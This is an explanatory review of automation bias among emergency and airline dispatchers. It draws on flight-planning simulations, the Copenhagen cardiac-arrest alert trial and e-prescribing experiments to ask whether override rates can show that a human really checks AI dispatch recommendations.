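# Automation bias among dispatchers, and whether override rates can verify a human in the loop

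## What do dispatchers decide, and what is automation bias?

An emergency dispatcher decides who gets which help, and in what order. When someone calls 911 or 112, the dispatcher works out from the conversation what has happened and how urgent it is, then sends an ambulance, fire engine or patrol car. There are rarely enough vehicles to send everyone the best one immediately, so each choice also determines who waits. Airlines, railways and electricity grids also employ dispatchers, who direct aircraft, trains and power stations.

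Software now recommends answers to many of these questions, and the companies that sell it generally promise that a person keeps the final say. Intrado (2026), an American supplier of 911 technology, said that no AI may send a crew, close an incident or take any other real-world decision "without explicit human authorization". The value of that authorisation depends on whether the person checks the recommendation before approving it. People who work with automated advice sometimes follow it instead of checking the available evidence themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is the main reason to ask for evidence that the promise holds.

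### One call, from answer to ambulance

In a large emergency dispatch centre, a call-taker talks to the caller while a colleague assigns the vehicles. In a small centre, one person does both. "Dispatcher" commonly refers to someone doing either job.

The call-taker confirms the address first, because an ambulance can set off before anyone knows what is wrong, as long as it has a destination. She then works out what is wrong and, in both main families of medical dispatch system, assigns the call to one of a list of chief complaints, such as chest pain or a fall (Bohm and Kurland, 2018, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*). Software may make its first recommendation at this stage, by recognising the condition. A program converts the call audio to text, estimates the probability of cardiac arrest, and shows an alert on her screen if the estimate passes a set threshold. In one evaluation covered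 by a scoping review (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*), the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for the dispatchers.

The dispatcher next decides the priority, such as whether to send an ambulance now with lights and sirens or wait until one is free. Software can also recommend the priority, based on the answers so far and sometimes the patient's records. Dispatch services tend to send too much help because sending too little can kill. Bohm and Kurland cite a Swiss service with an over-triage rate of 78% (a higher level of response than the patient turned out to need) and an under-triage rate of 4.6% (a lower level than needed). They also point out that there is no agreement on what levels of either are acceptable. Any error rate therefore depends on the standard chosen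 for judging whether a priority was wrong.

Finally, the dispatcher chooses which vehicle to send. The centre's computer-aided dispatch system, which tracks calls and crews, may rank the free ambulances by expected travel time and propose the top one. The dispatcher can accept that proposal or pick another ambulance, for example because she knows that a bridge is closed or because sending the nearest crew would leave half the town without cover.

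The dispatcher can check the software better at some stages than at others. During the call she can hear the daughter, and perhaps the father's breathing, so she has independent evidence for judging an alert. When she chooses the vehicle, she mostly looks at the same map and reported positions that the software used, so she has little basis for disagreeing with it unless she happens to know about the bridge.

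Police dispatch follows much the same order. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the Californian police chief Ramos describes a process that has hardly changed since the 1980s, in which a person answers the call, enters the details, sets the priority and sends an officer.

In other industries too, one dispatcher chooses among options ranked by a computer, with incomplete information and little time, but the safeguards differ. An airline dispatcher plans route and fuel before departure, and in the United States the captain shares responsibility for the plan, so a second trained person reviews it. A rail dispatcher may take a program's advice on which train should wait, but on signalled lines separate interlocking equipment blocks routes that would bring two trains into conflict. On many power grids, an optimisation program recalculates each plant's output every few minutes, and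 most of its instructions go out without individual approval. These dispatchers also get most of their facts from instruments, while an emergency dispatcher depends on what a frightened caller tells her. Often, no second person or separate equipment checks her decision.

### Four kinds of dispatch software

The oldest kind is the fixed question protocol, which need not involve AI. The Medical Priority Dispatch System, which Bohm and Kurland say is used mainly in English-speaking countries, gives the call-taker scripted questions and turns the answers into a code. Criteria-based dispatch, more common in the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe, also lists complaints but relies on the call-taker's experience to guide the interview. This difference matters when AI is introduced, because call-takers who have led their own interviews have had more practice at forming a view first than those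 who are used to a system producing the answer.

A statistical risk score, by contrast, comes from a model that developers fit to past calls with known outcomes. The model estimates how likely a new patient is to be seriously ill. Such a score can be more accurate than people overall but more likely to give a patient too low a priority, which is the more dangerous error. One model in the review by Lee and colleagues classified 60.8% of cases correctly, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists, and it over-triaged far less. But it under-triaged 8.1% of cases, against 6.7% for the specialists. A dispatcher who raised some of that model's low priorities might well be doing her job properly.

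Unit-assignment software deals with vehicles rather than diagnoses. The simplest version ranks crews by distance. More complex versions predict travel times from live traffic or weigh sending a crew to one call against keeping enough cover for the next. Lee and colleagues include a study that predicted ambulance response times to decide when to send a drone carrying a defibrillator. The study estimated that its model could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes.

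The newest tools use language models, which can summarise and translate calls, suggest questions, or talk to callers directly. Only two studies in the review used a large language model as the main model. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, picked the most urgent of several ambulance requests in written scenarios. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Current models are far stronger, so those percentages are a poor guide to how well a tool bought today would perform.

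Overrides are harder to define for tools that suggest questions or summarize calls, because their output is not always a discrete recommendation. A dispatcher either accepts or rejects a risk score or a proposed ambulance. But if an assistant suggests a question and the call-taker never asks it, it is unclear whether she has overruled the assistant. A summary that leaves out a patient's slurred speech recommends nothing, yet it may well determine the call's priority.

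### How far AI is in use

In *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described AI as gradually entering the centres as a decision-support tool for staff. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to the newer State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals.

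That number includes both centres that have relied on a tool for a year and centres that are still watching sales demonstrations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026), published the same week, reports a much higher share from research by the professional association APCO International and the vendor RapidSOS. Both accounts name the same three priority uses, so they may well describe one survey, with "exploring" covering more centres than "evaluating".

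The three uses are call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. Carey reports that respondents thought AI should start with routine work like this and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. None of the three involves recommending a call's priority or which ambulance to send, so the share of centres where a dispatcher approves or rejects an AI's assessment of urgency must be smaller than 42%, probably much smaller. Ramos describes the programmes that assess urgency as limited pilots.

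AI use is further along on non-emergency lines. In Utah, 24 of the 28 emergency call centres already use AI for non-emergency calls, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. In Snohomish County, Washington, a voice agent has taken more than 220,000 such calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The county is also piloting an assistant that offers dispatchers notes and reference questions during emergencies.

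The voice agents are probably harmless when they handle noise complaints, but they also decide whether a call is an emergency. The Snohomish agent transfers a call to a human dispatcher if it identifies an emergency or the caller asks for a person. If neither happens, no dispatcher sees the case. A promise of human approval for every dispatch does not cover that decision, because there is no dispatch to approve.

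Research on the tools is thin. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for work published between January 2021 and August 2026 and ended up with 18 studies. Eleven concerned recognising or classifying the patient's condition, five concerned dispatch decisions such as priority and routing, and two were simulation work that fitted neither group. Six of the 18 appeared in 2021, none in 2024 and two in 2026, which is not the curve one would expect from the sales figures. (The reviewers left out conference papers and preprints, where a good deal of AI work appears, so the true count is higher.)

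Eleven of the 18 studies built a model and tested it on retrospective data. None of the eleven tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked calibration, which means checking whether, for example, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to be ill. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden, and together they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. Most of this literature therefore measures how often a model is right about old calls, and much less of it examines what dispatchers do when they see the model's answer during a live call.

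### Automation bias, its two errors and its opposite

Automation bias can lead dispatchers to make two kinds of mistake: missing a cardiac arrest that the software didn't flag, and treating a false alert as a real arrest. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of one cardiac-arrest program after it had gone into service. It flagged 84.5% of arrests and raised no alert on 97.1% of other calls, and 17.1% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that in every 10,000 calls there are about 70 arrests, of which the program flags 59 and misses 11, and that it raises about 288 false alerts.

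An omission error is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert, and it can happen in the 11 cases the program missed. The program tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Suppose the daughter says her father is breathing, but the call-taker can hear slow, irregular gasps, a common sign of cardiac arrest, and no alert appears. If the call-taker takes the lack of an alert as reassurance and holds off on giving instructions for chest compressions, she has made an omission error.

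A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. Strokes can lead to this error because callers often report them as something else. In a Salt Lake City study that Bohm and Kurland reviewed, callers reported about one stroke patient in ten as a fall. Suppose a daughter calls to say her father has fallen, and the software gives the call a low priority. She then mentions that he cannot lift his left arm, a sign of stroke, but the dispatcher confirms the low priority.

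Agreeing with the software is not itself the error in either case. A dispatcher who weighs what she hears and reaches the same answer as the software has not shown automation bias. A dispatcher who agrees with the software when she has no contrary evidence, and no way to get any, has not made a commission error, even if the patient is harmed.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard automated advice that would have improved the decision. The 288 false alerts show how it might develop. A call-taker who has seen five out of six alerts turn out to be false may start to dismiss them unread, including the correct one about the man in the kitchen. Her scepticism is reasonable given that error rate, but it becomes aversion when following the alert would take only one more question about his breathing and she does not ask it.

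### What a human in the loop is supposed to add

Dispatch services usually guard against errors in automated recommendations by putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or change each one before it takes effect. Lee and colleagues want dispatchers to keep the final decision and the authority to override the AI, and want centres to document the AI's output, the overrides and the final decisions so that others can audit them.

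An override is a final decision that differs from what the machine recommended. The override rate is the share of recommendations that are overridden:

$$o = \frac{\text{recommendations overridden}}{\text{recommendations made}}$$

If the software proposes an ambulance 1,000 times in a month and dispatchers send a different one 40 times, the override rate, *o*, is 4%. Most systems already store both the proposal and the vehicle sent, so the rate is easy to compute, which makes it an attractive way to show that people are really deciding. But it can miss a dispatcher's decision when the software fails to detect a cardiac arrest. If the software only raises alerts, the absence of an alert may not count as a recommendation, so the log would show no override when a dispatcher acts on the gasps she hears.

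The promise that a human has final authority makes three separate claims: the dispatcher can overrule the software, she uses independent judgement when she approves its recommendations, and she catches its errors. A centre could make the first claim true by adding an override button while the other two remained false. Approving recommendations without judging them is called rubber-stamping. On a screen it can look the same as careful agreement, because the dispatcher clicks to approve the same proposal either way, so it takes other evidence to show that her approval is more than a formality.

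## Do dispatchers follow automated advice too much or too little?

Dispatchers have followed automated advice both too much and too little. Pilots and airline dispatchers using a flight-planning program were drawn towards a poor route when the computer proposed it early. But emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised hardly more cardiac arrests with an on-screen alert than without one. Few studies have looked at dispatchers directly, and most could detect only one kind of mistake, so the design of each study matters.

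### A flight planner with one bad suggestion

In the early 1990s, a research group centred on Ohio State University studied how much a computer should help with a plan, and how early. It built a program for rerouting an airliner in flight, a job that pilots, air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers share. Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested it with 30 professional pilots (*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*). Layton, McCoy and colleagues then ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, 1993).

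All 30 pilots had the same weather maps and worked through the same four cases, and the program calculated fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots used each of three versions, which differed in who came up with the route. In the drawing version, pilots clicked from waypoint to waypoint and the computer proposed no route. In the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the automatic version, the computer put a suggested route on the map as soon as the case opened, though pilots could still draw or request others.

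Smith and colleagues picked the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The automatic version suggested going east, through a gap between two severe storms that could easily grow together. The program treated the forecast, in which the gap stayed open, as certain. It would propose a more sensible route to the west only if the pilot accepted light turbulence and light rain.

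| Version | Pilots who explored more than one general direction in detail | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan with one design as with the other, but the counts were only four and one. If the design made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples), so the counts alone are weak evidence. The experiment is still persuasive because the pilots thought aloud as they worked, which lets readers see how the suggestion affected them.

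All 30 pilots opened the radar display, and nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out a route in another direction, more than in either other group, so they did look beyond the computer's route. Several of them then checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount forecast for the last third of the flight, and rejected the route for that reason alone. That left the computer's route, which they took without asking what would happen if the forecast for the two storms was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

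The pilots did check, so this is not automation bias in its plainest form. A record of their mouse clicks would have made them look diligent, but they tested the alternative harder than the suggestion and accepted the suggestion by default.

In the first case, the computer's route was reasonable, and the results show the more familiar pattern, in which pilots who are given a route explore less. Six of the ten pilots in the drawing group worked out several routes in detail, compared with one in each of the other groups. All ten displayed the network of airways, but only five of the automatic group did. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the process of drawing a route. To finish a route north of the storm, a pilot had to look closely at the waypoint where he would turn south, where he could see how close the direct line ran to the storm. Six of the ten chose to pass further north in case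 the forecast was wrong. A pilot who received a finished line on a map of the whole country had no particular reason to look at that waypoint, and most of those who got their route from the computer never raised the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

Pilots also chose poor routes without the suggestion. In the second case, four of the ten pilots in the drawing group went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not opened the map of winds and so did not know about the headwind. Only one pilot in the other two groups combined went south. In the San Antonio case, the one pilot in the drawing group who chose the poor eastern route did so by picking the best-looking next waypoint each time, without ever comparing east with west. Another went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western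 route needed. Smith and colleagues conclude that making people do more of the work does not by itself protect against bad plans, and they object to "overreliance" as an explanation because it does so little to identify what went wrong.

The percentages above are for pilots, so the 40% figure does not measure how often dispatchers accept bad advice. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997), which drew on all 57 participants, reported that a computer suggestion made early in a person's evaluation of a problem can change how they assess the situation and weigh the alternatives. A poor suggestion could push them strongly towards a poor decision. This is the best direct evidence that dispatchers sometimes follow a machine too far, but it comes from a simulation more than 30 years old in which participants planned flights rather than handled emergency calls.

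### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best evidence in the other direction comes from real emergency calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The dispatchers there are nurses and paramedics. A program analysed the calls and triggered an alert for each suspected cardiac arrest. The trial randomly assigned each alert to be shown to the dispatcher or only recorded. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

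The researchers randomised 5,242 alerts in this way. They checked the patients against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and kept 654 confirmed arrests for the main analysis. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when the alert was on the screen and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. Dispatchers recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after an alert appeared, or 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the system hid it. They began instructions for chest compressions about equally often, in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of calls with a hidden one.

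Yet the program detected 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In 22 of the 318 calls with a visible alert, the dispatcher failed to recognise an arrest that the program had correctly flagged. Blomberg and colleagues interpret this as a failure to comply with the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have trained the dispatchers more.

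That may be right, but the trial was unlikely to detect a benefit. The researchers planned its size around a difference of ten percentage points, the gap between the program and dispatchers in their earlier study. But the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged, and these seem to have been the easier ones. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, which would be a large share of the possible improvement. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without visible alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better when the alerts were hidden, which would have further reduced the measured benefit.

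A bigger limitation for judging automation bias is that the researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls after randomisation, including 4,283 false alerts, where the registry showed no cardiac arrest. This was sensible for studying whether alerts help dispatchers to recognise real arrests. But a commission error requires a wrong recommendation, and the main comparison contains none. The 93.1% and the 90.5% would have been the same even if the alerts had persuaded dispatchers to treat hundreds of fainting fits as cardiac arrests.

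The trial also didn't measure omission errors, because it included only calls that triggered an alert. That excluded the 15% of arrests that the program missed (about 165 patients). Dispatchers in the trial also had little reason to be reassured when they saw no alert, since the system hid about half of the alerts and server trouble kept the program from processing a quarter of all calls. In ordinary service, with every alert visible, they might well start to take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is not in arrest.

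The only failure the trial's main comparison could reveal was ignoring correct advice, so the trial does not show that emergency dispatchers are immune to automation bias.

The excluded calls could have filled much of this gap. The false alerts were also randomly divided, with 2,122 in the group that saw alerts and 2,161 in the group that did not. If dispatchers sent the full cardiac-arrest response more often when they saw a false alert than when the system hid one, the difference would measure how much the alerts misled them. Blomberg and colleagues report that 1,519 of the false alerts received less than the full response, but they combine the two groups in that figure.

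### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

The program's alerts were correct 17.8% of the time, while dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest were correct 55.8% of the time. A dispatcher who learned from experience would therefore give an alert less weight than her own suspicion.

The dispatcher also had the call itself to go on. The alert appeared 83 seconds in, on average, and by then she had heard a good deal. Of 100 typical alerts, about 18 are for real cardiac arrests. Judging by the calls where the alert was hidden, she would recognise 16 of those without help, so the alert can change the outcome only for the other two. To catch them, she has to act on alerts that contradict what she has been hearing, and nearly all of those are false.

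One can work out how valuable a caught arrest must be to justify this. Let *p* be the chance that an alert she doubts is correct, *B* the benefit of catching an arrest that she would otherwise miss, and *C* the cost of sending the full response for nothing. Acting on the alert is worthwhile if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For an average alert, *p* is 0.178, so the benefit of following a correct alert has to be at least 4.6 times the harm of following a false one. That threshold is easy to meet when a life may be at stake, but the alerts that matter are the doubtful ones. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full response. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest, so the benefit would have to be about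 28 times the harm.

That is quite possibly true in a city with ambulances to spare, since the 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. Where every ambulance is already busy, each unnecessary one may leave another patient waiting, and recognising an arrest sooner only improves the odds of survival. A dispatcher in the middle of a call cannot settle this. Whoever sets the program's threshold is in a better position to, because a higher threshold would give fewer false alerts but more missed arrests.

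So the 22 missed arrests don't establish algorithm aversion, since dispatchers may instead have been sensibly discounting a source that is usually wrong. The trial's protocol may have made things worse, because heeding an alert meant sending everything immediately. A dispatcher who thought there was perhaps a 5% chance of an arrest had no prescribed intermediate response, such as going back to check the patient's breathing before deciding.

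### Software for the simple cases, judgement for the hard ones

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, examined how dispatchers chose ambulances when they had a system that could assign them automatically. The more complex the event, the more the dispatchers tended to choose ambulances by hand instead of using the system. The researchers note the irony, since organisations install such systems largely to help people cope with complicated situations.

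Whether this is algorithm aversion depends on how well the software handles the hard cases. Suppose a coach has overturned on a motorway, and the dispatcher knows from the radio that the northbound carriageway is blocked and that one crew is about to run out of oxygen. She is right to take over if the software has neither fact, but if it has both and can also coordinate 15 ambulances better than she can, she is abandoning it when it would help most. Use of the software falls in both cases, so distinguishing them would require comparing the results of manual and automatic assignments for events of similar complexity. Even that comparison could be biased, because dispatchers choose which events to handle themselves.

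Software may indeed have less to go on in hard cases. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) follows specialist critical care dispatchers and looks at three steps where software might assist them. At the first triage step, they have little information, but it is all of one kind and sits in a single system. The later decisions draw on several systems and on whatever comes from the scene, usually sound and sometimes video. The staff foresaw more serious problems with automated support at these later steps. They also wanted any suggestion to include the intermediate steps they would have taken themselves. These were opinions about hypothetical tools, so they are not evidence of how the staff would behave with a real one. They do fit the Ben-Gurion result, though, because harder decisions depend more on information that reaches the dispatcher but not the software.

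Call-takers have been criticised for following the older question protocols both too little and too much. In Norway, where they use a criteria-based index, failure to use the criteria as intended has delayed ambulances and may have left some patients with too low a priority. Denmark has a similar index, and one concern there is that its very detailed output may lead people to fixate on the wrong problem. Here too, a departure from the recommended path can be a mistake or a correction, and telling which requires knowing the patient's outcome.

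Airline dispatchers accept automated advice at some of the lowest rates. In a trial with American Airlines, Google offered dispatchers alternative flight plans that avoided contrails, the condensation trails behind aircraft that contribute to global warming. The trial covered about 2,400 flights from the United States to Europe. According to Ritchie's *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds*, dispatchers had an avoidance plan available for 1,232 of those flights and used it 15% of the time. Contrails fell by 63% on flights that actually followed such a plan, and by 12% across all 1,232.

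The 85% figure should not be used as evidence of whether dispatchers trust machines, even though they mostly didn't take good advice. Taking it was voluntary and unrewarded, and the plans often involved unfamiliar climbs and descents in mid-flight. Ritchie thinks many dispatchers were simply busy. An airline dispatcher's main concerns are safety, fuel and punctuality, and she can pass over an optional climate measure without having formed any view of the software behind it.

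Dispatchers routinely adjust computer-generated flight plans by hand. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) reports that in two or three cases in the same trial, they adjusted an avoidance plan so that it went through the region it was meant to avoid. They were using their own judgement, but their screens showed these regions only from above, so they could not see which altitudes to avoid. The paper also suggests that avoidance might work better if every plan on offer took contrails into account. Dispatchers would then accept more avoidance plans without judging the advice any differently.

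Novelty does not seem to fully explain low acceptance. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines used the routes proposed by their route-shortening software around 30% of the time in a 2020 trial, and about as often after the airline had formally adopted it, according to Popular Science's *This change shaved 5.3 minutes off flight times*. That rate alone can't show whether the unused routes were bad or the dispatchers were stubborn, but Aerospace America reports that the software prompts dispatchers for a reason, such as the weather, when they dismiss a suggestion.

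### When each tendency appears

Whether the person has formed a view before the advice arrives seems to matter most. The pilots in the automatic group saw a complete route before they had properly looked at the weather, and it shaped what they looked for. The Copenhagen dispatchers had been listening for more than a minute before the alert appeared, and had to weigh it against what they had already heard. If this is right, displaying a priority as soon as the call-taker has typed in the complaint carries more risk of automation bias than interrupting her later, but a later interruption makes her more likely to dismiss a correct alert.

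The form of the advice probably matters as well. A pilot who rejects a route on a map has to produce a better one, whereas a dispatcher can dismiss an alert by carrying on with the call. Dismissal becomes more attractive when false alarms are frequent or when there is any sign that the software lacks information the dispatcher has. A poor suggestion is harder to reject when its flaw doesn't show on the screen, as in the San Antonio case, where the program's suggestion relied on the storms following the forecast.

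These conclusions are inferred from studies that differ in almost every respect, and no experiment has varied the timing of advice during real emergency calls. The evidence that dispatchers follow advice too much comes from 57 people in a flight-planning simulation, with about ten in each group. The evidence that they follow it too little comes mainly from one trial in one city, using a program whose alerts were mostly false. The other randomised trial in emergency dispatch, Sweden's MADLAD, tested risk scores for patients, which call for a different kind of decision from an alarm. The Ben-Gurion study describes when dispatchers use software but doesn't assess whether they are right to.

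The case that most concerns the public is one where the software assigns a call too low a priority and the dispatcher has to notice that the caller's account contradicts it. None of these studies measured how often dispatchers notice. The closest evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw some incorrect risk scores.

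## Does a heavier workload make people check the machine less?

A heavier workload probably makes people check automated advice less thoroughly, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it also makes them miss more of the machine's errors. The evidence is stronger that simply having the advice makes people check less, even when they are not especially busy. A centre that adds staff for busy shifts could therefore still have dispatchers approving wrong priorities on quiet ones.

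### Why a dispatcher might stop checking

Psychologists have several explanations for automation bias, which predict different effects of a busy shift. One is limited attention. A dispatcher who is listening to a caller, typing an address and following the radio has little attention left for judging a proposed priority. If this is the main cause, her checking should get worse as tasks pile up and recover when the workload falls.

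Checking also takes time. A dispatcher may have to radio the crew to find out whether the proposed ambulance can get through, and on a busy shift another caller waits while she does it. She would then give up the slow checks first and keep the quick ones, such as rereading the call notes.

Learned trust depends more on the software's record than on the current workload. After several hundred good proposals, a dispatcher expects the next one to be good too. She would then check little even on quiet shifts, and check more for a while after catching an obvious mistake. A busy shift matters mainly because she sees those several hundred proposals sooner.

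Because errors are rare, even a dispatcher who knows the software makes mistakes can be discouraged from checking it. If one proposal in 200 is wrong and she handles 50 in a shift, she could check every proposal and find no errors on more than three shifts in four. People are also bad at spotting rare things, even when they are looking for them. The proportion of wrong proposals is the same on busy and quiet shifts, so rarity alone should not cause a difference between them. But it does make checking an obvious task to drop when a dispatcher doesn't have time for everything.

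### Watching a machine while doing something else

In the classic aviation experiment on shared attention, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants caught them. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

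After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those using one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

So neither competing work nor a machine with constant reliability was enough on its own to make people check the machine less. Dispatchers usually have both, since they always have other work to do and their software's performance changes little from hour to hour.

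However, the experiment compared having other tasks with having none, not a heavy workload with a normal one. Even on a quiet shift, a dispatcher talks to callers and crews. If any competing task weakens her monitoring, she may already be monitoring badly at normal workloads, and a rush would make less difference than expected.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. The students who had it made both omission and commission errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rates were far below those of students who relied on the instruments alone.

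Trust explains some of this. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace how Skitka's group changed its view. In the group's earlier work, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a recommendation that the available data contradicted. In a study published in 2000, this link was fairly weak. The group attributed the difference to the contrary data having been easy to see in the earlier work, and argued that vigilance and effort matter much more than belief when information is harder to get. If that is right, workload should do the most harm at the stages of a call where checking takes effort, such as choosing the vehicle from the same map that the software uses.

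In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working, overlaps with automation bias, and that attention is central to both. Someone who trusts the machine feels safe shifting her attention to other tasks that seem to need it more. Her attention can also lapse while she is looking at the right display, which would explain why some people look at contrary evidence and still follow the machine. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, the review lists workload and time limits among the factors that influence bias. It also found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. By that reasoning, an aid that tells a dispatcher to "send ambulance 12" is riskier than a map showing each crew's travel time.

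### Harder prescriptions, same errors

Lyell and Coiera's (2017) literature review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people doing a single task, although the prevailing view in human-factors research was that it occurs only when people juggle several. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias depends on how much mental effort a decision takes, though few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against an unaided comparison.

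If mental effort is the cause, harder cases should produce more bias. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system, and one of the drugs listed for each patient was dangerous to them. In three cases, the system correctly gave an alert about that drug. In three others, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off.

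The researchers also varied the difficulty. A simple case had three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information, while a complex one had eight drugs and 17 pieces of information. In another set of simple cases, the system interrupted students and made them calculate a dose from three figures they had to find and remember. Students could consult a standard drug reference throughout.

| Type of case | Missed the dangerous drug, alerts off | Missed the dangerous drug, wrong alerts | Left out the safe drug, alerts off | Left out the safe drug, wrong alerts |
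|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts did a great deal of harm in every row. With wrong alerts, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the complex cases than in the simple ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. Interruptions made no significant difference either.

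This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that workload drives automation bias, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Lyell and colleagues chose the number of students to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so the experiment could have missed smaller ones. When the alerts were wrong, almost four in five students missed the dangerous drug even in the simple cases, which left little room for complexity to increase that share. A single interruption is also milder than what happens in a dispatch room.

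The same experiment also logged when students opened the drug reference and for how long, which shows how much they checked. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analysed these logs, leaving out the interrupted cases. Students who opened the reference at least once spent 34% of their time in it when the alerts were off, compared with 18.2% when the system gave correct alerts and 26.6% when it gave wrong ones. The alerts reduced checking, and students who checked less made more errors when the alerts were wrong.

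Complexity also reduced the share of time students spent checking the reference, from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. Complex cases took about twice as long, so the total time in the reference was roughly the same (about a minute, going by the median case). But students had to spread that time over eight drugs instead of three, which left about 8 seconds per drug instead of 18.

One possible reason people checked each drug half as much but made no more errors is that many of the checks did little good. Among students who opened the page on a safe drug that the system had wrongly flagged, 45.9% left the drug out, although the page contradicted the alert. For these students, a log of opened pages would have recorded a check that changed nothing. Students may also have kept up the checks that mattered and skipped the rest, since they opened the page on the dangerous drug about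 as often in complex cases as in simple ones.

An earlier analysis of the same students fits the workload explanation even less well, because those who missed the dangerous drug had experienced lower mental load than those who caught it. Checking takes effort, so these students probably found the task easier because they skipped the checking, rather than making errors because the task was easy. Similarly, a dispatcher may feel comfortable with her workload because she has stopped checking.

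### Less time for each decision

A deadline differs from a complicated case because it limits how much checking people can do at all. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and listed time limits, workload and task complexity among the factors that affect the bias. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. Depending on it more may be the right response to having less time if the aid is better than a hurried person at finding targets.

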